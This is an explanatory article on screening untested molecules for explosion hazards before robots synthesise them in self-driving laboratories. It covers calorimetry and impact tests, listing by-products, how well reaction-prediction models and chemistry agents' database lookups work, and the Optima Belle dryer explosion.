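# Screening Untested Molecules for Explosion Hazards Before Automated Synthesis

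## What the screen has to decide

Explosion-hazard screening is the practice of judging, before anyone makes a substance or handles much of it, whether that substance might decompose violently. The United Nations (2019) describes it in the *Manual of Tests and Criteria*, the rulebook that governments and manufacturers use to classify dangerous goods, as a combination of theoretical appraisal and small-scale tests. It covers raw materials, intermediates and by-products as well as the product itself. (The manual has since reached its eighth edition, which UNECE's *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2025) amends.)

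Screening for explosion hazards developed around the judgment of human chemists. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so software must also make part of that judgment. A screen is an automatic test between the planning software and the robot. It checks for energetic hazard, meaning a substance's capacity to decompose by itself with rapid release of heat or gas.

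Suppose an AI planner on a drug project proposes making 2 grams of a small nitrogen-rich heterocycle, a ring in which several of the atoms are nitrogen rather than carbon. Nobody has made this molecule before. The robot has the reagents loaded and will seal them in a vial, heat the vial overnight at 80 °C, evaporate the solvent and scrape out the dry solid for weighing. Every command is valid, and the hardware can execute all of them. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, calls the gap between a well-formed command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

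The screen has to consider more than whether a molecule contains a tetrazole, a five-membered ring with four nitrogen atoms. Losartan, a common blood-pressure drug that patients take daily, contains one. Yet *Screening Protocol to Identify Potentially Explosive Compounds in Early Stage Development* (Tickner, Gillespie and Hoyle, 2015) reports that AstraZeneca's safety group puts tetrazoles of low molecular weight in its higher-risk class.

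### Energy without air

A burning log takes its oxygen from the air, so the air supply limits how fast it burns. An energetic substance has no such limit because its molecules contain everything the reaction needs. Their weak bonds break, and the atoms rearrange into very stable products such as nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water. Breaking a single bond between two nitrogen atoms takes roughly 160 kilojoules per mole. Forming the triple bond in nitrogen gas releases about 945, nearly twice the energy needed to break three single bonds. The difference is released as heat, and the products are mostly gases, which push on their container.

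Chemists call a functional group associated with explosive behaviour an explosophore. Familiar examples include azides, nitro groups and peroxides. A molecule that carries one may still sit on a shelf for years, because breaking the first bonds takes energy. According to University of Illinois safety guidance updated in May 2026, possible triggers include heat, mechanical stress, light, metals and sparks, and sensitivity to each varies with the compound.

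Decomposition energy is the heat, in joules per gram, that a substance releases when it decomposes. A reactive group contributes less per gram in a heavier molecule, because inert atoms make up more of the weight. For example, NOAA, a US government agency that runs a chemical-safety database, associates 160 to 180 kilojoules per mole with the diazo group of diazonium salts, which are common intermediates in dye and drug chemistry. That is about 840–950 J/g in a salt of molar mass 190, but only 320–360 J/g in one of molar mass 500.

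Those two results fall on either side of a line that regulators use. Under the United Nations procedure, an organic substance with a decomposition energy below 500 J/g need not go through the tests for explosives. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature rise is

ΔT = Q / c,

where Q is the decomposition energy and c the heat capacity. With c at 2 J per gram per kelvin, the figure that the manual uses for an organic peroxide in a worked example, 500 J/g means a rise of 250 K. Dissolve the compound in ten times its weight of a solvent with the same heat capacity and the rise falls to about 23 K. The robot's evaporation step removes exactly that protection.

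### Energy, sensitivity and speed

People often confuse three separate properties of a substance: how much energy it can release, how easily it starts to decompose, and how fast the pressure then rises. A substance can score high on one and low on another.

Differential scanning calorimetry (DSC) is the usual way to measure decomposition energy. It heats a few milligrams of sample beside a reference and records the heat that the sample releases or absorbs. Tickner and colleagues write that AstraZeneca seals 1–3 mg in a gold-plated high-pressure crucible and heats it at 5 K a minute up to 500 °C. The size of the heat peak gives the decomposition energy. DSC does not measure gas production.

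The type of crucible can change the decomposition energy measured by DSC. *Photochemically Mediated Ring Expansion of Indoles and Pyrroles with Chlorodiazirines*, a 2023 synthesis paper, repeated an older measurement on a diazirine, a reagent with two nitrogen atoms in a three-membered ring. The older work used a pan with a pierced lid. In a sealed crucible, the decomposition temperature was about the same, but the energy was about 30 kJ/mol larger. Scientific Update, a training firm for process chemists, warns that gas escaping from an open crucible can mask a large release of heat and even make it look like heat absorption. A published DSC value is therefore weak evidence that a compound is safe if the crucible isn't stated.

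DSC also gives an onset temperature, the temperature at which the instrument first detects decomposition, and this is the easiest number to misread. It depends on the instrument and the heating rate, and laboratories do not all define it the same way. The chlorodiazirine paper lists "initiation" temperatures of 50–62 °C and, for the same seven compounds, "onset" temperatures of 77–92 °C. Impurities also affect it; according to NOAA, traces of copper or tin can lower the onset for diazonium salts. The onset also falls with scale, because a large mass loses heat slowly and warms itself. Tickner and colleagues say the drop can be 100 K, so an onset of 170 °C in the calorimeter would not by itself show that a large batch is safe to hold overnight at 80 °C.

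Impact, like heat, can start a decomposition. Impact sensitivity is how readily a blow sets a substance off, and the Fallhammer test measures it by dropping a weight on a small sample. AstraZeneca tests up to 49 joules, the energy of a 10 kg weight falling about half a metre, because it considers that normal plant work never delivers more. A substance that explodes at 2 joules or less, the energy of a 1 kg weight falling 20 centimetres, is too dangerous to transport. The amount of energy a substance releases is a poor guide to its impact sensitivity. Tickner and colleagues cite 2-methyl-4-nitroindole, which gives a positive result when heated strongly in a closed space but which they class as unlikely to be shock-sensitive.

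To measure how fast pressure rises, AstraZeneca seals about 3 g of material in a thick glass tube, warms it slowly and times the climb from 200 to 400 pounds per square inch (roughly 14 to 28 bar). A time of 100 milliseconds or less marks the material as potentially explosive. Times vary widely among ordinary reagents. Hydroxybenzotriazole hydrate, a nitrogen-rich heterocycle used to join amino acids, took less than 4 milliseconds. Benzoyl peroxide at 70–75% strength took less than 2 milliseconds, while t-butyl peroxide took 5,000. Tickner and colleagues regard the rate of pressure rise as a better sign of explosive properties than decomposition energy alone.

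The timed tube test can also be wrong. 5-Nitro-3-pyrazolecarboxylic acid took 140 seconds, which appeared to be a comfortable pass. It then failed the Koenen test, a United Nations test that heats a substance in a steel tube with a small vent and records whether the tube bursts. The acid gives off gas in a mild step before it decomposes energetically, and the timed test had measured the mild step.

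A decomposition can travel through a material as a deflagration or a detonation. In a deflagration, the reaction zone moves more slowly than sound does in the unreacted material, according to the *Deflagration* entry in NIST's lexicon of forensic terms. In a detonation, it moves faster than sound, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' process-safety glossary. Which one occurs depends on the conditions as well as the substance. The US Department of Energy's *High Explosive Deflagration* entry notes that confinement raises the pressure, temperature and reaction rate, and may turn a deflagration into a detonation.

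### Why a few grams matter

Laboratory chemists usually rely on smallness for safety. If a reaction overheats or froths, the fume cupboard contains it. Tickner and colleagues accept this as a basis for bench work on one condition, that no explosive is present at any stage, whether as a reagent, a passing intermediate or an isolated product. Their reason is a short summary of expected injuries, which they take from a 1994 handbook of hazardous chemicals:

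- 1 g: serious injury to a person holding the material
- 10 g: very serious injury to a person close to it
- 100 g: almost certain death for anyone in very close proximity, such as a person holding it

These are rules of thumb for explosives in general, and a weakly energetic compound would do less damage. Even so, the planner's 2 grams are within the range.

The same reasoning clears much automated work because the amounts are so small. *Click. Screen. Degrade. A Miniaturized D2B Workflow for Rapid PROTAC Discovery* (2026) describes making 192 candidate drug molecules from azides in a single plastic plate. Each well received 2 microlitres of a dilute solution containing 100 nanomoles of azide. If the product has a molar mass near 1,000 g/mol, that yields about 0.1 milligrams per well and about 20 milligrams across the plate, all in solution. The paper still advises treating every organic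 azide as explosive, which is sensible for the stock bottles. The screen would have to flag all 192 wells if it considered only structures, but it could clear most of them if it also considered amounts.

### What automation changes

Closed containers suit robots because a capped vial prevents spills and evaporation, but the cap also traps gas. Azo initiators, which chemists use to start radical reactions, release nitrogen as they decompose, and *Thermal Hazards Assessment of Three Azo Nitrile Compounds Using AKTS* (Aljovic, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the rapid pressure increases that follow. Each molecule of azo-isobutyronitrile releases one molecule of nitrogen, so by the gas law, 1.6 g decomposing in a vial with 10 millilitres of free space would produce about 25 bar at room temperature, without counting the effect of any heat released.

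Drying is probably the step that needs the closest scrutiny. The University of Illinois guidance warns that the pure or dry compound is often the most sensitive form. The nitroindole mentioned earlier took 68 milliseconds in AstraZeneca's pressure test when dry and counted as potentially explosive, but with only 4% water it took 1,436 milliseconds and passed. A robot that runs the evaporator until the weight stops changing will dry the compound past that 4% level.

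Handling can also set off a sensitive compound. The Illinois guidance advises chemists to avoid grinding, vigorous stirring and ultrasound with sensitive compounds, and not to use metal spatulas on those that metals can set off. The azide workflow extends this advice to metal syringe needles. Many automated instruments do several of these things by default and apply the same force to every sample.

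The number of compounds also matters. A chemist who makes one new compound a week can spend an afternoon reading about it, but nobody does that for 192 compounds in a day. At that pace, even a small error rate leads to repeated mistakes.

Safe-SDL's main criticism is that laboratory safety rules assume a trained person in the room who recognises the signs of a runaway reaction and acts. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most current platforms cannot manage a safety incident without human oversight. Their alarms mostly detect a temperature or pressure above a set limit, and miss leaks, colour changes and odd noises. An alarm typically shuts down the whole system, which helps with a leaking pump but is much less effective against a decomposition that supplies its own heat, and useless against one that doubles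 its pressure in 4 milliseconds.

Automation has the advantage of keeping people at a distance while the reaction runs. But someone eventually opens the enclosure to collect the samples, which after an overnight run may include a dry, sealed solid that no one has looked at. The reason to check before the run is that people have little chance of noticing trouble and almost no time to respond to it. Lee and colleagues want the scheduling software to block unsafe sequences. They also observe that generative models in chemistry, which often learn from structures without rules of reactivity, tend to produce unsafe candidates.

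### Judging a substance that does not yet exist

According to the United Nations manual, small preliminary tests are essential before anyone handles larger quantities of a suspected explosive. But even a small test needs a sample. Tickner and colleagues give the following amounts.

| Test | What it examines | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| DSC | heat released on warming | 1–3 mg |
| Fallhammer | response to a blow | 100 mg of solid per drop, eight drops |
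| Mini-autoclave | speed of pressure rise | about 1 g |
| High-rate Carius tube (AstraZeneca's pressure test) | speed of pressure rise | about 3 g |
| Time/pressure | violence after ignition in a closed vessel | 5 g per trial, three trials |
| Koenen | effect of strong heating in a vented tube | 27 cm³ per trial, three trials |
| Trauzl | explosive power | about 30 g |
| Gap | whether a detonation passes through the material | about 1 kg |

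Classification for transport can require far more material. *Explosives*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, bases the number of small packages for one series of tests on a total volume of 150 litres.

A definitive answer therefore comes only after synthesis. To learn from a Koenen test whether the planner's compound is explosive, someone would have to make roughly forty times the 2 grams in question. DSC needs only milligrams, but a robot or a person must still make them, and until then the only evidence about the new molecule is its structure. According to Tickner and colleagues, when an explosophore is present, nobody can predict with certainty how the material will be classified without doing experiments.

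Structure can still help chemists decide what to test. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes work towards tozasertib, a cancer drug candidate. From the structures alone, the chemists suspected that one intermediate, a salt containing nitro groups, was hazardous, and they expected another salt to be harmless. DSC supported their prediction about the second salt. The suspect salt passed one published formula for estimating impact sensitivity but failed a more cautious one. The worst result was for 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, which could plausibly form if the suspect salt broke down. Both formulas classed it as able to propagate an explosion.

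A screen working at this stage cannot reasonably give a plain yes or no. It has five possible outputs:

- Allow: the run goes ahead as planned.
- Limit: the run goes ahead with a smaller amount or a restriction, for instance that the product stays in solution.
- Test: the robot makes only enough for a small test such as DSC, and the rest waits for the result.
- Refer to a person: a chemist with safety training decides.
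- Refuse: the run does not start.

For the planner's heterocycle, "limit" or "test" looks more useful than an outright refusal, provided that even the milligram batch is safe to make.

The screen needs the proposed structures, their amounts, and the conditions the robot will expose them to: the highest temperature, whether the vessel is closed, how far the solvent will evaporate, and any scraping or grinding. The structures have to include more than the target. In the tozasertib work, checking only the two salts would have missed 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, and a planner's request may well name only the reagents and the intended product.

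## Listing every substance the run could produce

Some AI agents already check the safety of a planned synthesis, but they may check only the product. *SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to choose and run scientific software. Given salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, the agent predicts the product, aspirin, and retrieves its safety record from PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The reaction also makes acetic acid, which the agent doesn't look up. That omission is harmless for aspirin, but in some other routine reactions the by-product is the most energetic substance in the flask.

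Most reactions leave more than one extra substance behind. *OPRD-Imp* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 784 impurities that chemists observed in 229 reactions, all from papers on drug manufacture. The median reaction had three impurities, and twelve reactions had ten or more. Only 341 of the impurities formed through a side reaction in the step itself. The rest were leftover starting materials and reagents, or contaminants that came in with the starting materials or from an earlier step. Of these contaminants, 101 had reacted further. A screen therefore has to follow substances from one step to the next.

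### What belongs on the list

Isolated intermediates are the easiest to list because they appear in the planner's output. The robot will dry and weigh each one, so each needs the same scrutiny as the final product.

A route written only as starting material and product leaves out short-lived intermediates, which exist only in solution. In an example from the University of Illinois guidance, replacing the amino group of aniline with iodine produces a diazonium salt along the way. The salt is very dangerous as crystals, so the guidance suggests running the reaction in one pot, without isolating the salt. A robot that cooled the flask partway through and filtered off any solid would defeat that precaution.

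By-products often come from the reagent rather than the starting materials. Chemists commonly join an acid to an amine with a coupling reagent such as BOP, which activates the acid and releases hydroxybenzotriazole. The target amide may contain no explosophore, but the hydrate of hydroxybenzotriazole took less than 4 milliseconds in AstraZeneca's pressure test. Tickner and colleagues also report that the hydrate exploded in the Koenen test with a 3 mm vent, and even an explosion with a narrower 2 mm vent counts as a danger.

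Solvents can react too. The standard warning is about azide salts. Sodium azide can form explosive diazidomethane with dichloromethane, and triazidomethane with chloroform, according to Stanford University. Both solvents are so common that a planner may treat them as inert, and they may be added only during work-up, the washing and extraction that follow a reaction. Treitler and Leung (2022), in *How Dangerous Is Too Dangerous?*, objected to a published triazole preparation partly because of the risk of azide reacting with solvent. They consider three kinds of reaction too dangerous for a general laboratory, all because of hazards other than the triazole itself: those that use hydrazoic acid in full molar amounts, form transition-metal azides, or combine inorganic azide with dichloromethane.

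Reagents can react with the equipment to form explosive compounds. Azide solutions form shock-sensitive salts on lead, copper, zinc, silver or brass, and the University of Illinois warns that even dilute solutions can deposit enough over time to cause a serious explosion. Because each run might add only a trace, the screen would need a running total of deposits on metal fittings and in waste lines, as well as a list of substances for each run.

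Software often strips counterions, the ions that balance the charge of a salt, so that it can compare the main molecule with a database. Tickner and colleagues put perchlorates in their higher-risk class, so a screen that removes perchlorate would miss that hazard. Ions in solution can also form new pairs, so if one reagent introduces perchlorate, the list should include its combination with every positive ion present.

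The list should include whatever forms when leftover reagent is quenched, or destroyed, at the end of a reaction. For example, acid turns azide ion into hydrazoic acid, one of the substances that worried Treitler and Leung. UC Santa Barbara's *Sodium Azide and Organic Azides* describes it as a toxic gas. The original reagent should also stay on the list because some may survive the quench, and the Illinois guidance attributes many explosions to incomplete quenching.

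Evaporation concentrates everything that does not boil off. Florida State University tells chemists not to concentrate azide-containing reaction mixtures by rotary evaporation or distillation. Some solvents also form peroxides in storage, and the peroxides collect in the residue even though no one added them.

### Building the list

A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Write out every step of the planned route with its reactants, reagents, catalysts, solvents, counterions, quench and washes, and the metals that touch the mixture.
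2. Add the intermediates in the accepted mechanism.
3. Run a reaction-prediction model on each step and keep its less likely outcomes.
4. Check all the pairs against tables of incompatible chemicals and records of past incidents.
5. Carry forward anything that might survive into the next step, and repeat steps 2 to 4 there.
6. Merge duplicates.
7. Give each substance a greatest possible amount and a state.

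The impurity module in ASKCOS, an open-source program for planning syntheses, offers a template for step 3 (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025). It considers minor products, over-reaction, dimers, adducts with the solvent, and reactions among only some of the reactants. To find over-reaction, the software can feed the product back in as a starting material. Kim and colleagues give a typical case, in which an amine should replace one chlorine on 2,4-dichloropyrimidine but replaces both. Considering subsets of the reactants also covers what could form if a robot's pump fails to deliver one of them.

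Step 4 needs two kinds of source. The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program from NOAA and industry partners, applies general rules. It sorts chemicals into 68 reactive groups, according to the *CRW Manual* from JNIOSH, a Japanese government safety institute. For each pair of chemicals, it returns one of four results: hazard expected, no hazard expected, hazard possible under certain conditions, or self-reactive. According to AIChE's *CRW Overview*, the program also lists the gases a mixture may give off, covers materials used in pipes and containers, and lets users enter their own chemicals. Twelve substances make 66 pairs, which a computer can check easily.

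The worksheet checks chemicals only in pairs and does not predict catalysis, so it would not show that a trace of copper makes a diazonium salt decompose at a lower temperature. JNIOSH describes the worksheet's predictions as rather conservative and drawn only from the literature. They can also understate hazards. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2* corrected a few group combinations for which the worksheet had not accurately predicted hazardous reactions.

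Incident libraries record particular accidents and near misses. The best known is the CAS Chemical Safety Library, which began at the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit, and has belonged since September 2023 to CAS, the American Chemical Society's data division. Anyone can download it, or search it by name or by SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of text. It holds more than 500 records but has grown slowly. Chemistry World reports that it started with 25 records, almost shut down in 2018 for lack of money and technology, and had to deal with companies' worries about trade secrets and legal liability. A match is a good reason to stop the run, but because the library has so few records, finding no match is very little evidence that a substance is safe.

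The screen should merge duplicate entries, since every extra entry is another chance of a false alarm. It should convert each structure to one standard form, keep salts whole, and add up the amounts of the same substance that come from different paths. It shouldn't merge a dissolved entry with a dry one.

### Amounts and states

The greatest possible amount follows from whichever ingredient runs out first. If making one mole of a substance takes aᵢ moles of ingredient i, and the robot loads nᵢ moles of it, then

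m_max = M × min(nᵢ / aᵢ),

where M is the molar mass. The formula assumes complete conversion, and the screen should not reduce the answer by a predicted yield.

Suppose the robot couples 0.5 mmol of nicotinic acid, a B vitamin, with 0.6 mmol of pyrrolidine, a ring-shaped amine, using 0.6 mmol of BOP and 5 g of solvent. The acid runs out first, so at most 0.5 mmol of the amide can form. The amide has a molar mass of 176 g/mol, which gives a maximum of 0.5 × 176 = 88 mg.

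| Substance | Limited by | Greatest amount | During the reaction | After evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amide product | acid, 0.5 mmol | 88 mg | dissolved | dry |
| Activated ester (short-lived intermediate) | acid, 0.5 mmol | 120 mg | dissolved | dry, if the reaction stalls |
| Hydroxybenzotriazole | BOP, 0.6 mmol | 81 mg | dissolved | dry |
| Leftover BOP | BOP, 0.6 mmol | 265 mg | dissolved | dry |

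Checking only the target would cover 88 mg of an unremarkable amide and miss up to 81 mg of hydroxybenzotriazole. The amount of BOP, rather than the acid, limits this by-product, because water in the work-up could break down the excess BOP and release more. The maximums in the last three rows cannot all occur together, because every benzotriazole ring comes from the same 0.6 mmol of BOP. Adding their weights would therefore count the same atoms more than once.

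Evaporation changes the last column but not the amounts. If hydroxybenzotriazole released 1,000 J/g (a round figure for illustration), 81 mg would release 81 joules with or without solvent. That heat would warm a mixture with 5 g of solvent by about 8 K, but would warm the dry compound alone by 500 K, using the earlier heat capacity of 2 J per gram per kelvin. A base wash might remove most of the compound before evaporation, but the screen should include this reduction only if someone has measured it. The removed compound would then be in the waste bottle, which needs its own entry.

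For higher-risk compounds, Tickner and colleagues advise against isolating more than 100 mg and recommend keeping larger amounts in at least five times their weight of solvent. An 88 mg product is below that threshold, but a run 15% larger would exceed it.

A substance can be in several states at once, such as dry, heated and sealed, and the screen should record the worst combination it could reach, including through plausible faults. Tickner and colleagues warn that a failed condenser can let the solvent escape from a heated solution, so a compound left overnight in hot solvent may need a "dry and heated" entry even if the plan includes no evaporation step.

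### How well models predict the extra substances

Models of reaction outcomes have improved quickly, mostly at predicting the main product. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced FlowER, a model that represents a mixture as a grid with a row and a column for every atom. Each off-diagonal cell counts the electrons that two atoms share, and each diagonal cell counts the electrons that an atom does not share. The model predicts how these numbers change in one elementary step, with the changes always adding up to zero, and repeats this until the reaction is over. Because each run starts from slightly different random noise, repeated runs can give different products, including side products.

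Tracking atoms matters for a screen because if a model loses atoms, its predictions don't show which substances they ended up in. Joung and colleagues compared FlowER with two versions of an older model that writes products as text. Fewer than a third of the older model's single-step predictions kept all the atoms heavier than hydrogen. Even so, the older model's better version found the full path to the reported product on its first attempt slightly more often than FlowER did, 92.0% of the time against 88.8%. FlowER did better when both models could offer two or more candidates, which is closer to what a screen needs.

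Those scores are for familiar reaction types. FlowER's first-attempt accuracy on twelve types absent from its training ranged from 0% to over 90%. After training on 32 examples of each, it passed 80% on eleven. Joung and colleagues also tested it on 22,000 reactions with no assigned class, taken from 2024 patents. A deliberately narrow search recovered 351 of the products, or 1.6%. FlowER doesn't account for temperature or concentration, so it cannot distinguish an hour at room temperature from a night at 80 °C.

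Newer models are better at producing alternatives. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* shows a 2026 model, MAELLE, recovering a plausible minor product as its second candidate, while the second candidates from two text-based models were garbled copies of their first. *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer* (2026) reports that its model is more accurate than FlowER and samples more than 100 times faster. Faster sampling helps find rare outcomes because it allows more runs. If a side reaction has probability p in each run of the model, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, that is about 3% in 32 runs and 96% in 3,200.

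More sampling helps only if p is realistic. In one ASKCOS example, the three listed outcomes have probabilities of 0.9726, 0.0273 and 0.0001. Tu and colleagues caution that such probabilities track accuracy on average but may be misleading for a particular result, so dropping every outcome below 1% would be a poor way to shorten a hazard list.

General-purpose language models look weaker here, at least in tests from mid-2026. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a simple statistical model beat every language model at predicting reaction outcomes, except for Claude Opus 5 on one reaction class. Most of the language models, though not the Claude family, predicted too often that reactions would work. That error would make a screen miss leftover reagents. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) set 319 problems on mechanisms, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored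 22.3%. The marking accepted only exact matches, so it may have rejected some reasonable answers.

None of these results measures how often a model finds a hazardous by-product. Kim and colleagues built their collection because the large public reaction datasets do not systematically record impurities, which left no proper way to test side-product predictions. They publish no model scores on it, so the detection rate is still unknown.

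### Why the dangerous reactions are missing

Reaction models learn mainly from patents, which describe reactions that gave the desired product. FlowER's training data is narrower still, because Joung and colleagues worked out mechanisms with templates for 252 well-described reaction classes, then kept only the steps that led to the reported product. Side reactions often fall outside such classes. Kim and colleagues found that standard classification software could not name the reaction behind 58% of the true side products, compared with 19% of the main products. Many of the unnamed reactions were genuine transformations, such as over-reactions, eliminations and rearrangements, that have no single reaction name. A model that works step by step might still predict them.

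Successful reactions in the training data can also lead a model to treat a dangerous pair as safe. FlowER did badly at transamidation, in which one amine displaces another from an amide. Joung and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on many mixtures in which amines and amides did not react with each other, and had learned to treat them as unreactive. The same could happen with azide and dichloromethane, because every patent that used both and reported only the intended product would count as evidence that nothing else forms.

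Explosions rarely enter reaction datasets because they leave no product to isolate and no yield to report. They may be recorded in an incident library, if anywhere. There are about 500 incident records, compared with the 1.1 million patent reactions that Joung and colleagues started with. Chemists also avoid combinations they know are dangerous, which keeps those combinations out of the data altogether.

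Even careful records can omit impurities. Excluding unanalysed one-pot stages, Kim and colleagues include 19 steps for which the original papers mention no impurity. None of those papers reports complete conversion, and their yields range from 44% to 99%, so something else was probably present. For the same reason, a known bad combination should not be removed from the list just because a model fails to predict it. Entries from the worksheet and the incident library should stay until a chemist rules them out.

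## What databases and language models can say about a new molecule

Once the screen has its list of substances, the quickest check is to look each one up. This works best for common reagents. Hydroxybenzotriazole and the other reagents in the nicotinic acid example have suppliers, data sheets and database records, so a search should find their known hazards in seconds. A molecule that nobody has made has no record, so the result of the check depends on how the software treats an empty search.

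### How chemistry agents look for explosives

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an early agent that gave the language model GPT-4 a set of 18 tools. One of them, ExplosiveCheck, searches PubChem by a molecule's name or CAS number (its identifier in the CAS registry). It reports the molecule as explosive if PubChem gives its rating as "Explosive" under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme behind the hazard labels on chemical bottles. ChemCrow runs this check automatically when a user asks for a synthesis.

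The paper does not specify what ExplosiveCheck returns when PubChem has no record. Another tool, SafetySummary, condenses PubChem's safety data and lets GPT-4 fill any gaps as long as its output states that it has done so. PubChem has no data on a new molecule, so the whole summary could be guesswork. This was already a practical problem in 2023, because ChemCrow also helped to find a new light-absorbing molecule, which chemists then made.

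ChemCrow's third safety tool checks a compound's CAS number against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. These lists are meant to prevent misuse and do not cover accidental explosion hazards, so a compound's absence from them does not show that it is safe to heat in a sealed vial.

SciToolAgent, the agent that looked up aspirin, has two checks. The first, for explosiveness, converts the structure into a CAS number and searches PubChem for that number. A new molecule has no CAS number, so this check fails at the first step. The second compares structures with a set of hazardous compounds that Ding and colleagues collected by searching PubChem for "toxic". In their demonstration, it flagged 4-chlorophenol, the product of phenol and chlorine. The agent runs this second check only after using tools that its developers marked as high-risk.

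The comparison uses fingerprints, which are lists of small structural features that a molecule either has or lacks. A common measure of overlap is the Tanimoto coefficient,

T = c / (a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules and c is the number they share. SciToolAgent averages this with two similar measures and issues a warning only if the result exceeds 0.95. Two molecules with 50 features each would score 0.948 if they shared 48 of them, and so would just avoid a warning. In practice, a threshold this high recognises compounds that are already in the store and very little else. A new azide would pass unless a near-twin was there.

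Later tools still depend on PubChem. ChemMCP's *SafetyCheck* (2025) accepts a structure directly, but a language model then summarises whatever safety data PubChem holds for that molecule. The tool also compares the structure with a database of controlled chemicals, which again concerns regulation rather than explosion hazards.

ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools for AI agents from a Harvard laboratory, handles missing data more carefully. Its PubChem tool now returns one error if no compound matches the name and another if the compound exists but its record has no hazard section. An earlier version gave the same message for both. When PubChem keeps the data in an external table, the tool adds a note that an empty value "is not evidence that no data exists".

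The code's comments also describe an older bug that made the tool read only the first hazard statement in each group, so it listed benzene as flammable and toxic to aquatic life but not as a cause of cancer. PubChem lists physical hazards first, so an explosive label would usually still have appeared, though a second physical hazard might not have. The tool takes a name or a PubChem number rather than a structure, so an agent could not submit the planner's untested heterocycle.

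These tools all rely on what someone has already recorded. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) found the same limit in an agent they tested for misuse, which could recognise dangerous compounds mainly if they were already known.

### What an empty answer means

Even a known compound may lack a hazard warning. PubChem provides its laboratory safety summary only for compounds that have a GHS classification. According to AIChE, GHS has no hazard statement for the peroxides that form in stored solvents. A tool that reads only GHS labels therefore cannot report them. AIChE also describes safety data sheets that don't mention explosives formed by evaporation or side reactions.

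PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* marks the older codes for "unstable explosive" and "mass explosion hazard" as obsolete, so software that searches by code needs both the old and the new ones. GHS also puts self-reactive substances and organic peroxides in separate classes, so a search for "Explosive" alone could miss them.

A screen should therefore keep different kinds of empty answer apart:

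| Lookup result | What the screen can conclude |
|---|---|
| Label for an explosive, self-reactive substance or organic peroxide | Flag the substance |
| Measured decomposition data for the same substance in the same form | Use the data, along with the test conditions |
| Record that lists only other hazards | Weak evidence of safety at most |
| Record without hazard data | Nothing about energetic hazard |
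| No record | Nothing about energetic hazard |
| Search failed or timed out | Nothing; try again |

Only the first two rows are conclusive. A substance that falls in any of the next three should still go through the structural checks and calculations, and the lookup should not count as evidence that it is safe.

### The Optima Belle explosion

People can make the same mistake as software, even with a commercial chemical. On the night of 8 December 2020, a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in Belle, West Virginia, killing one worker and throwing debris almost half a mile. The fullest account is *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency.

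The dryer contained more than 8,000 pounds (about 3.6 tonnes) of sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a chlorine-releasing solid whose crystals hold two molecules of water for each unit of the salt. Optima Belle was heating the solid to drive off the water and leave the anhydrous salt, which can serve as a disinfectant. The company was doing the work under contract for the supplier, Clearon, and had never run the process before.

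Before the first batch, staff searched PubChem, the American Chemical Society's website and CAMEO Chemicals, a hazard database for emergency responders. One employee told the CSB that there "wasn't much information available". Clearon's data sheet gave a decomposition temperature of 240–250 °C and stated that hazardous reactions "Will not occur". A product bulletin gave a storage limit of 60 °C without explaining it. Since the plant's steam could heat the dryer to only 130 °C, Optima Belle concluded that overheating could not make the compound decompose.

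The runaway began about 160 °C below the temperature on the data sheet. Operators had already shut off the steam, but the contents kept warming slowly. At about 83 °C, the temperature and pressure began to rise exponentially, and the dryer burst.

Tests after the accident used accelerating rate calorimetry (ARC), which heats a sample in small steps and lets almost no heat escape once the sample starts to heat itself. In a closed cell, a sample of the dihydrate weighing less than 4 grams began to heat itself at 81.9 °C and destroyed the cell. The CSB attributes the low temperature to confinement, which keeps the released water vapour in close contact with the solid. A capped vial in a robot's heating block could also trap water vapour around another hydrate and lower the temperature at which it starts to heat itself.

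Warnings existed, but the plant's staff had not found them. One of Clearon's competitors stated on its data sheet that heating the compound above 80 °C could start a self-sustaining decomposition. A European registration file described the explosion hazard of heating it in metal containers. The CSB found estimates online that packages of it could start to decompose by themselves at temperatures as low as 45 °C. Clearon had a 1989 paper with calorimetry on the dihydrate, but more than a year after the explosion, the employee who had compiled the information for Optima Belle still did not know of any such tests.

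Reading more data sheets might not have settled the matter. The CSB compared sheets from six suppliers. One described the compound as not explosive, while another included the phrase "May mass explode in fire". A screen that followed most of the sheets, or used only the first one it found, could easily have passed the compound. It would be safer to act on the most serious credible warning and let a chemist resolve the conflict.

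The CSB found that PubChem's record did not contain enough information to show that the dihydrate could decompose dangerously, and in July 2023 it recommended a correction. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, PubChem then added the explosion hazard, decomposition data and the history of the accident. The board closed the recommendation on 9 November 2023, almost three years after the explosion. The correction covered only one compound. The summary does not mention a new GHS label, so a tool that reads only labels might still miss the hazard.

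Simple calculations would have done better than the lookup. When the CSB later applied readily available screening methods, including the O.R.E.O.S. hazard score, all of them identified the dihydrate as highly hazardous. *PubChem and OREOS explosive potential* (Stuart, 2023) quotes a PubChem staff member who thought the database could compute three of that score's five inputs.

### Borrowing data from a similar molecule

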